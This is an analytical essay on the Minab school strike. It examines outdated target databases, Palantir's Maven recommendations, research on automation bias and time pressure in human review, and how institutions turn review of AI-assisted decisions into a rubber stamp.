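Joseph Dempsey, an analyst at a London defence institute, identified a missile shown in a video as a type of Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. He did not rule out a previously unknown missile, according to the Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. At a press conference on 4 March, the Pentagon also showed a map of its strikes with a mark at Minab's location.

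The military's preliminary findings also held American forces responsible, two US officials told Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*. One official called the strike a "targeting error" and said the military had mistaken the school for part of the base. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, conceded that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

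President Trump's statements about the strike have varied. On 7 March he said, "It was done by Iran." By June he was saying "Nobody did that on purpose", which sounds like an admission of a mistake, but on 24 June he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." Kalaycı (2026) writes in *Minab'daki Okula Yapılan Saldırı Tarihi Değiştirdi* that Trump has accepted that old intelligence or a wartime error may have been the cause, while questioning the public evidence. His doubts are hard to reconcile with what the US military found within two weeks.

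### How the record stayed wrong

The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering data by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two other intelligence databases were never connected to it.

The changes to the school were visible in satellite images. Besides the wall, the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

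In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the correction never reached the people planning strikes. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. The Decoder's headline describes the analyst's note as "saying one was a school", but the article mentions only that the analyst flagged changes at the site. The difference matters because a note about a new wall, for example, would have been much easier to overlook than one identifying the building as a school.

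When the war began, CENTCOM took its coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database. The New York Times reported that the images behind the strike were seven years old. If so, they dated from about 2019, after the wall and playground markings had appeared. They may therefore have shown signs of the school, unless their resolution was too poor. If the signs were visible, the planners lacked both newer images and a careful review of the old ones.

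People inside the military knew that the data was old. CNN's sources said that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026).

### The unpublished inquiry

The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. It completed the first two for the Minab strike within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July, according to *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent.

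A US official told CNN that a separate investigation, announced in March, was intended to replace the third stage. CNN's other sources said the two could have run at the same time. They also said CENTCOM had allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders who were still striking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

The investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April. The US official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. In July, more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version within a week, and a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing".

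Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. A month after the elections, Kalaycı was still citing only the preliminary findings. On 6 December the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported calls for justice after a lawsuit was filed over the strike (*Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*, 2026).

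### What officials told Bloomberg about Maven

Officials involved in the inquiry blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to Bloomberg's September investigation. The cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff, none of whom assessed the site before the strike.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays part of the investigation, in which the officials said that military records labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The article adds that Maven cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, but does not report how long anyone spent examining the school.

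Some CENTCOM staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it was providing. A reviewer who expected Maven to flag old images could have had an extra hour and still seen no reason to check their age.

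### Was it the AI or the old data?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported in March that people had made the mistake. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign said the compound would have been a deliberate target, from a list the United States had built over decades. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. According to Futurism, officials also told the New York Times that the cause was "human error".

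Much of Albergotti's account describes how the process normally works. It does not establish that anyone carried out the final review of this building. It also appeared six months before Bloomberg's sources described Maven recommending the site. Still, the two accounts are compatible. People left a wrong entry in the database, and Maven used it in a list of recommendations. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes roughly this position, arguing that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but sped up its use and reduced the opportunities to verify it.

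On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said he believed that AI had helped with targeting but a person had made the final decision. This is consistent with Bloomberg's description of Maven as informing a human decision. His statement doesn't show how closely that person examined the site.

### Would more time have caught the error?

More time at approval would probably not have helped. The officer who approved the strike presumably saw a site labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and would have seen the same label after another minute. The label was also right about the surrounding area. Cooper testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, so an officer who asked whether the Guard still used the compound could have been told, correctly, that it did, and still have approved a strike on the school. Albergotti similarly argues that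 reviewers with only outdated information and no newer photographs to compare it with would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

An approver could have asked in a few seconds how old the images were. On learning that they were seven years old, the approver might have sent the target back for a fresh check. But someone else would have had to do that check, and CNN's sources said officials had already passed over such warnings.

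Reviewers would probably have caught the error if they had spent more time during validation looking for new evidence. The school had a website, appeared in Iranian business listings and had a play area visible on Google Earth. Finding one of these might have taken fifteen minutes. Fifteen minutes for each of a thousand first-day targets comes to 250 hours, or 12.5 hours each for twenty people. The force had been planning against this set of targets for months, so it could have done that much checking without delaying the war.

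More time with the old file would have helped much less, since several earlier reviews had left the entry unchanged. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told Turse that the images and initial intelligence a targeter receives are "just the start".

The best evidence for haste concerns this stage. According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg report, an order for an extensive assault came in the last days of February and left staff much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. The rush may explain why nobody made a final check, but it cannot explain why the entry stayed wrong for years. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that a command has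 no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

CENTCOM could also have asked the intelligence agencies to vet the site. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM requested it for Minab. If the agencies did vet the site, they also missed the school, which weakens the case for blaming haste.

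A working link between the databases would most probably have prevented the strike. The correction would have had almost seven years to reach the target database and would have protected the school no matter how fast the staff worked in February. Military experts told Albergotti that a site identified as a school would have come off the target list. Maven would also have had a correct entry.

This depends on what the analyst wrote and whether anyone acted on it. A link might only have sent an alert to a crowded inbox, and someone would still have had to change the entry. A link also helps only when someone has already noticed a mistake. A fresh check before the strike would better protect a school that no analyst had flagged.

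Haste was therefore probably a contributing cause at most. It may have removed the last chance to catch the error, but the military had missed earlier chances when it was not under time pressure. The UN mission found that the failure to update the database in the years before the strike "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible.

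### What CENTCOM changed

CENTCOM had revised its procedure by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Staff now have stricter rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. They also use more open-source intelligence, such as public websites and maps, to see what civilians are doing near a target.

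CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir also made dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Palantir describes the new functions as a way to catch inaccuracies "that human review missed". Some CENTCOM staff had wrongly assumed that Maven was already doing a similar check.

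Comparing the target list with public maps would have had a good chance of finding the Minab school. Software can do this for thousands of targets, but people would still have to check the ones it flagged. If Maven flagged 100 targets on a list of 1,000 and each took an hour to check, the work would take 100 staff hours. A commander in a hurry could skip the flags, as officials reportedly skipped the earlier warnings. Reviewers may also come to assume that a target without a flag is safe to strike, and nobody has published a test of how many wrong entries the new functions miss.

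The changes only partly fix the original fault. Maven can flag an outdated entry but cannot correct it in the authoritative databases, so the error stays there until a person corrects it.

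## What errors can a person catch in seconds?

A person can catch an error in a few seconds if the evidence for it is on the screen, such as a bus inside a box labelled "missile launcher". How often people catch such errors depends on the time limit, how much they trust the software and how often it is wrong. Psychologists have tested all three factors, mostly on students and paid volunteers examining faces, luggage or medical images. Nobody appears to have published how often military staff catch errors when checking real target folders against a deadline.

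### Speed and accuracy

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. People with five seconds per bag were more likely to miss a weapon than people with ten. Participants uncovered each image piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could see that those with less time searched less of each safe bag before passing it. A bag that got no answer in time counted as safe, which probably added to the misses.

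Extra seconds help less once a person has taken in the available information. People working at their own pace take five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, accuracy was about 60 per cent when the faces appeared for a fifth of a second, and close to 90 per cent both at two seconds and with no time limit.

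Psychologists explain this trade-off with evidence-accumulation models. Someone looking at a blurred shape picks up noisy evidence from moment to moment, some of it suggesting a launcher and some a lorry, and keeps a running total. The decision comes when the total reaches a threshold on one side. A high threshold takes longer to reach, but noise alone is less likely to carry the total to the wrong side. In the simplest version, the drift-diffusion model:

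chance of a correct decision = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2av/s²))

average decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av/s²)

Here v is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, s is the amount of noise, and a is the distance from the starting point to either threshold. Suppose a reviewer takes ten seconds on average and is right 90 per cent of the time. Halving a cuts the average time to about three seconds and accuracy to 75 per cent. Doubling a raises the average time to about 24 seconds and accuracy to almost 99 per cent.

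Time pressure seems mainly to reduce how much evidence people require before they decide. In *Dynamic control of decision and movement speed in the human basal ganglia*, people told to be fast settled for less evidence but gathered it no faster. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* also found that people required less evidence, but they processed it faster, so they may partly compensate by working harder. A tighter deadline can also make people less accurate even when they take just as long to decide, as *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* found.

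*What can evidence accumulation modelling tell us about human social cognition?* describes a starting bias in these models, meaning that a person begins closer to one answer before any evidence appears. A machine's recommendation can be modelled as such a bias. If the recommendation moves the ten-second reviewer halfway towards approval, the reviewer accepts 97.5 per cent of correct nominations instead of 90, but catches only 67.5 per cent of wrong ones. If a deadline then halves the threshold and the bias stays the same, the bias alone reaches the threshold and the reviewer approves without looking.

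### Leaning on the machine under pressure

Relying on a machine's advice can be sensible. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. Those under time pressure followed the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Rice and colleagues suggested using time pressure to correct people's habit of overruling good automation.

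Whether deferring helps depends on which of the two is more accurate. When a person and an aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If their mistakes are unrelated, then:

chance that the aid is right = r(1 − h) ÷ [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)]

where r is the aid's accuracy and h the person's. With an aid that is right 92 per cent of the time and a person who is right 65 per cent of the time, the aid wins about 86 per cent of disagreements. With the old figures that Bloomberg reported for Maven and its analysts, 60 and 84 per cent, the software would win only 22 per cent. An analyst who deferred to it to save time would usually be swapping a right answer for a wrong one. In the 2021 luggage experiment, the aid was right 85 per cent of the time and made people's results worse, because many of them could do better alone.

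Later experiments have had mixed results on this benefit, which may appear only when the target is hard to find. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray image. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The shorter limit harmed the performance of people who got the advice before inspecting the image as much as that of people without an aid, but it did no measurable harm when the advice came after they had inspected the image.

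*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also found that people missed fewer cancers when software checked their answer than when it marked the image from the start. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites an experiment in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the advice came first. Maven's yellow box appears before the user has looked at the object, which is quicker but possibly riskier.

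The face-matching study shows most clearly what happens when an aid is wrong. Hua's team recruited 129 people online and showed them 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and could then change their answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. Seeing its verdicts raised their accuracy from 65 to 79 per cent, but they would have scored 92.3 per cent by always agreeing with it. The gain was largest when they saw the faces for two seconds.

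The system was wrong about six pairs, which Hua and colleagues had picked because they were the most ambiguous for real software. On those pairs, seeing the wrong verdict cut people's accuracy by 44 per cent at two seconds, 45 per cent at five and 31 per cent at ten. The experiment had only two errors at each time limit, too few to show that the difference was real. The published counts imply that people's final answers on the six pairs were right roughly a quarter of the time. People switched to the wrong verdict 33 per cent of the time when their first answer had been a guess and about 7 per cent when they had felt sure. The photographs were no longer on screen by then, so participants with doubts could not look again.

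More deliberation doesn't reliably help people tell an AI's right advice from its wrong advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer rejected more of an AI's wrong advice, but also more of its right advice.

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a task close to strike planning. Participants had five minutes to match missiles to missions. In one scenario, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes. The odds that participants used the automatic planner doubled in that scenario, but overall scores did not change. The best score under pressure came from someone who accepted the planner's solution and then improved one part of it. The planner never broke the basic rules for matching missiles to missions, so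 the experiment could not show whether hurried people would notice such an error.

### When errors are rare

A person reviewing a machine's nominations is looking for wrong ones, and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When half the bags contained an item people were looking for, they missed 7 per cent of those items, and when one bag in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

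*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites tests in which this prevalence effect also appeared in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, who missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts. Forcing slower responses did not raise detection, and neither did having two people search together. The only remedy that did was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, and it also produced more false alarms.

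As software becomes more accurate and errors become rarer, the reviewer should become less likely to catch each one that remains, though the total number missed can still fall. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues found, screeners would miss 35 guns in a thousand bags containing 500, and three in a thousand bags containing ten. An army that improves its software can therefore expect fewer wrong approvals, unless it also nominates many more targets. But the human check removes a smaller share of the errors, and a commander who counts on it catching 93 per cent would be relying on a rate that applied when errors were common.

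Part of the reason is that the same clue is weaker evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer sees washing on a line beside a supposed command post, and washing is ten times as common at wrong targets as at right ones. If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong, the washing raises the chance of an error to 53 per cent, and almost anyone would stop. If 1 per cent are wrong, it raises the chance to only 9 per cent. A reviewer with a long queue might let that pass, although a 9 per cent chance of bombing a family's home is still a strong reason to check.

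People also check software less carefully once they have found it reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review of earlier experiments, which concluded that people accept more wrong advice from a consistently accurate aid than from one whose accuracy varies. The errors left in good software tend to be convincing, because developers can find and remove an obvious error, such as labelling buses as launchers, much more easily than a plausible one, such as a mistake about who lives in a house.

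### Attention over a long shift

Rarity also makes the work dull. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 per cent of screens for some participants and 50 per cent for the rest. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

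People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, especially when Ts were rare. In most of the analyses, rarity itself explained little once the researchers accounted for wandering attention. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably still has some direct effect, because two decades of other experiments suggest it does. They suspect their questions kept bringing people's attention back to the task, so minds may wander more in ordinary work.

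If this is right, the time reviewers spend on a screen is a poor measure of how carefully they examined it. People whose minds had wandered took slightly longer over screens without a T, so they would have looked more careful in a log of their work.

There is less evidence about performance over whole shifts. Hua's team cites findings that people get worse at matching faces the longer they do it. Older vigilance research found that people miss rare signals, but the signals in those experiments appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screeners look at images that stay in view until they move on. A reviewer of still images has the same advantage, but someone watching live drone video may not. These experiments don't show how much worse an analyst gets by the eleventh hour of a wartime night shift.

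### Tests with cadets, soldiers and doctors

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point. For each of ten aircraft, the cadets had ten or seven seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

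The comparison group followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of the trials analysed. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets were less than half as likely to do so. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser, whether machine or person, had been extensively tested.

The study suggests that training in AI helps, but the cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft. In practice rounds without a time limit they scored 77 per cent, against 52 per cent for the comparison group, and someone who can tell the aircraft apart needs advice less. The advice was also wrong about half the time, so the test could not show how the cadets would treat a system that had been right about the last two hundred aircraft.

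A much larger experiment found that soldiers can trust software too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. They showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Explaining the software's reasoning reduced this aversion, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

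Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describe what appears to be the same work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though they warned against relying on a single study. Their result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But it concerns willingness to approve strikes, and a suspicious reviewer may reject more valid targets without getting any better at recognising invalid ones.

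In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how pathology professionals handle real AI errors under time pressure. They asked 28 participants, more than half with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a ten-second countdown. On average the AI made the participants more accurate, but in 7 per cent of the assisted judgments, its wrong advice overturned an answer that had been on the right side of a clinical cut-off.

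That rate was the same with and without the countdown, at 19 cases out of 280, though 19 cases are too few to rule out a difference. The mistakes were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value instead of 19, and participants gave the AI's estimate more weight.

### How far the laboratory resembles a targeting cell

Experts doing familiar work seem to resist bad advice better than volunteers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that showed no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that showed it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. Trained targeting staff may therefore do better than the face-matching volunteers.

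But other differences favor the volunteer, who sees a wrong recommendation every few minutes, works for less than an hour and has no commander waiting for the answer. Shoker and Dorsey argue in *Testing the Limits* that armed forces should test software, staff, command structure and pace together, because a model's results in a static test are a poor guide to how people perform under pressure.

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to targeting than their size. Targeting staff very likely become less accurate under a tight enough deadline and miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, since trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same weakness. But a 30 per cent miss rate for guns in suitcases can't be used to estimate how often an analyst would miss launchers.

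### Visible and hidden errors

Kahn's team left the hardest rounds out of their measure of automation bias. In those rounds, something covered one of the aircraft's three identifying features, so looking longer could not show whether the advice was right. Many targeting errors are hidden in the same way, meaning that a reviewer can find them only with information that isn't on the screen. An error is visible if the information on the screen can reveal it.

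A reviewer can catch an error in seconds if the evidence against the strike is visible on the screen. For example, live video might show a family car parked beside a rocket launcher when the software has recorded no civilians nearby. But if the software nominates a former barracks that became a clinic last year, the roof and fence look the same as before and the file still contains the old label, so the evidence on the screen supports the wrong answer.

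The table applies the drift-diffusion model to both cases. It assumes that the old label and fence are as strong evidence for "barracks" as the car is for civilians. For the last row, it assumes that fifteen minutes is enough to search maps and public listings and that these searches find 80 per cent of clinics.

| Average time per target | Chance of noticing the car | Chance of rejecting the clinic as a target |
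|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 75% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 90% | 10% |
| 24 seconds | 99% | 1% |
| 15 minutes, with an outside search | 99% | 80% |

Increasing the review time from three seconds to 24 nearly eliminates the mistake about the car. The extra time makes the mistake about the clinic harder to catch, because the reviewer studies misleading evidence and becomes more confident in it. The reviewer catches 25 per cent of the clinic mistakes at three seconds only by luck, since a reviewer that hasty would also reject a quarter of the genuine barracks. Real reviewers won't match these numbers exactly, but none of them can tell when a clinic opened by looking at its roof.

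In Gaza, a person listening for a man's voice could tell in seconds that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that a man was using his brother's phone. Someone who saw only the target file for the school in Minab could not have caught the error.

Software can make some hidden errors visible by showing the missing information on the screen. The Pentagon says its civilian-protection centre has built a "civilian environment layer" for Maven. It also says an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, as Shoker and Dorsey report. That would reduce a fifteen-minute search to 27 seconds. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified the figure and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate. A reviewer could catch the error at a glance if the layer shows the clinic, but if the layer omits it, the reviewer has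 one more reason to believe the building is a barracks.

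## How do institutions turn human review into a rubber stamp?

Reviewers rubber-stamp decisions partly because they trust machines too much. But even a sceptical officer will approve almost everything if superiors reward only approvals and the officer cannot get at the evidence. No armed force has published records of how long its reviewers take, but journalists obtained such records from an American health insurer.

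### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna rejected claims. A system called PXDX checked each claim against the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the claim did not match, the system sent it to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

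Those reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 70 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each claim by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One recalled that signing 50 took ten seconds. The 1.2 seconds was therefore the time spent signing, and nobody had examined the claim.

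One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test, saying it was not "medically necessary", although the test had found the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overturned it and Cigna paid.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial withholds payment rather than care. It did not give a different figure for how long a review takes.

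The comparison with targeting fails in several ways. A patient can appeal a denied claim and get the money back, but a strike can't be undone. Cigna saved money whenever a doctor agreed with the software, whereas a force that bombs the wrong building has wasted a weapon. PXDX applied a fixed list, so its reviewers had less to judge than someone reading a target file full of uncertain evidence. Several people may also have studied a target before the final approval. The Cigna case shows that an organisation can have a person sign every decision without anyone examining the cases, but it doesn't show that armed forces do so.

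### Goals that reward approvals

Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Former doctors said the scorecards counted only denials, so a doctor who opened a file and approved the claim would have fallen behind.

Israel's targeting division judged its staff by how many targets they produced, according to one of +972 Magazine's sources. An analyst who spends half an hour discovering that a building is a clinic gets no credit for that work. Suppose one analyst spends five minutes on each target and approves them all, while another spends 20 minutes on each and rejects one in eight. In an eight-hour shift, the first produces 96 targets and the second produces 21.

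The military need for those extra targets may be small. Before the war in Gaza, the official in charge of Israel's target bank said that AI systems let the military generate targets faster than it attacked them. When a military has such a surplus, an analyst can reject a doubtful target without reducing the number of strikes. But the surplus soon shrank during the war.

The XVIII Airborne Corps' goal of a thousand decisions an hour avoids part of the rubber-stamp problem, because it counts targets dismissed as well as targets chosen. But it still rewards a quick decision as much as a correct one.

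### One permission for many cases

In 2014, Cigna was paying claims for a test of the nervous system without reviewing them. Staff estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added it. The people who approved the change had in effect decided those claims in advance, and the doctors who later signed the denials contributed little to the decisions.

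The Israeli army gave officers general permission to adopt Lavender's lists after checking a sample, and it gave another for civilian deaths. +972 Magazine's sources said that files on private homes in Gaza gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", staff could attack every target whose file gave a number of five or less. An official who had worked on earlier operations said that a house with that marking used to be approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived there. Under the directive, staff no longer had to judge whether attacking a particular man was worth the risk to five other people.

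Armed forces need general permissions, such as rules of engagement, because no commander can decide every shot. Later review of a case becomes a rubber stamp if the reviewer may check only whether the permission covers the case, and has no way to object that the permission suits it badly.

### Screens on which agreeing is easier

A Cigna doctor could confirm 50 denials in ten seconds, but had to open a patient's file to find a reason to disagree. If reading a file takes five minutes, questioning one denial takes as long as confirming 1,500. Two former doctors complained that the claims sent to them lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

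Less is known about military screens. CSIS describes Maven's software as proposing weapons as soon as the user selects an object, so agreement leads directly to the next step. The corps' tool for searching satellite images asked analysts to accept or reject each detection, which suggests that rejecting took no more clicks than accepting. But rejecting would still take more work if the analyst also had to find evidence and explain the decision to a superior. Public descriptions of Maven don't cover what a user has to do to reject a target at a later stage.

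### Signatures without the means to refuse

The Cigna doctor who signed van Terheyden's first denial letter had rejected some 60,000 claims in a month. She was formally responsible for a medical judgment, but the process did not show her his records. Insurance officials in Maryland, where he lives, told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. A former executive who helped conceive the process said Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea.

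An Israeli reviewer whose superiors told him to treat Lavender's markings as orders lacked authority more than information. Even if he had looked up the raw intelligence, he would have had no authority to refuse. In both cases the organisation could name a person who had made the decision, though that person had little power to decide otherwise.

### The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme

The US military created jobs for people who would raise doubts about targets, then eliminated most of those jobs. In August 2022, after years of heavy civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon issued a civilian harm mitigation and response plan. The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by the end of September 2025, according to the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026).

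One objective was to reduce target misidentification and the biases that contribute to it. The Army reopened a school for red teams, groups that argue against the prevailing view of a plan or target. The military's special operations command added training on cognitive bias to its mission rehearsals. Specialists at the regional commands studied how civilians lived in a combat zone, and sometimes acted as a red team and opposed strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required, trained staff and studied past harm.

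The programme was never finished. The Defense Department's inspector general found that by February 2025 seven of the objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which office was responsible for each action. Congress's audit office had recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set measures of whether the plan was working, but the Pentagon did not agree, so nobody can say how many wrong strikes the programme prevented.

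Shortly after taking office in 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders how far to cut the military's civilian-protection programme. Officials said he considered the focus on civilians "woke" and expected the commanders to agree. The choices were to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the 65 per cent cut, two rejected all three options, and none chose to end the programme, according to a ProPublica investigation published in Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

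CENTCOM asked to keep its full team of 16 and warned that cuts would mean an "increased risk of target misidentification". General Kurilla, its commander at the time, had pushed the XVIII Airborne Corps to adopt AI, so he evidently saw no conflict between faster targeting and having people question targets. Joseph Votel, a former head of CENTCOM, said in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the work was meant to inform commanders, not constrict them. The Army's acting secretary, however, called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

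Hegseth had still not announced a formal decision by April 2026, but the programme had mostly stopped a year earlier. Offices reassigned staff or lost them, the steering committee no longer met, and the Army ended funding for red-team instructors. One command official told DoD OIG that the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change. In April 2025, CENTCOM told The Intercept (2025) that its own team would keep working.

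By the time the United States attacked Iran, a staff of fewer than 200 across the military had shrunk to about two dozen, some of them part-time. CENTCOM had one person, though it had said it needed at least nine to function. Senators and CENTCOM's next commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, put the team's earlier size at ten, not 16, perhaps because one figure counts posts and the other counts filled posts. The cuts also removed specialists from the teams that develop targets, according to a letter from 11 senators (Office of Senator Luján, 2026). That loss probably matters most for review, because people on those teams can question a target before it reaches a commander's list.

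### How the Pentagon explained the cuts

In May 2026, Cooper confirmed to Senator Mark Kelly that the civilian protection team had gone from ten people to one (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). He said that protecting civilians had changed over several years from compliance into "part of the culture", and that "dozens, if not hundreds of people" took part. The other nine had moved to different jobs, where he said they still worked on safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Hegseth had told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) that "every resource necessary at every echelon" was available, including legal and intelligence staff.

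Cooper's argument has some merit. If one office is responsible for civilian protection, everyone else may leave it to that office, and the analysts who work on targets every day see far more of them than ten specialists could. At CENTCOM's average pace in the first 38 days of the war, one specialist working 12 hours a day would have had about two minutes for each target struck, and ten dividing the work would have had about 21 minutes. Either way, they could have examined only the most doubtful cases.

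But an analyst whose superiors want targets is less free to object than someone whose job is to object. Kelly asked what the nine people had done before the change. Cooper replied that they were helping CENTCOM move "from compliance to culture". That answer doesn't show who has taken over their duties.

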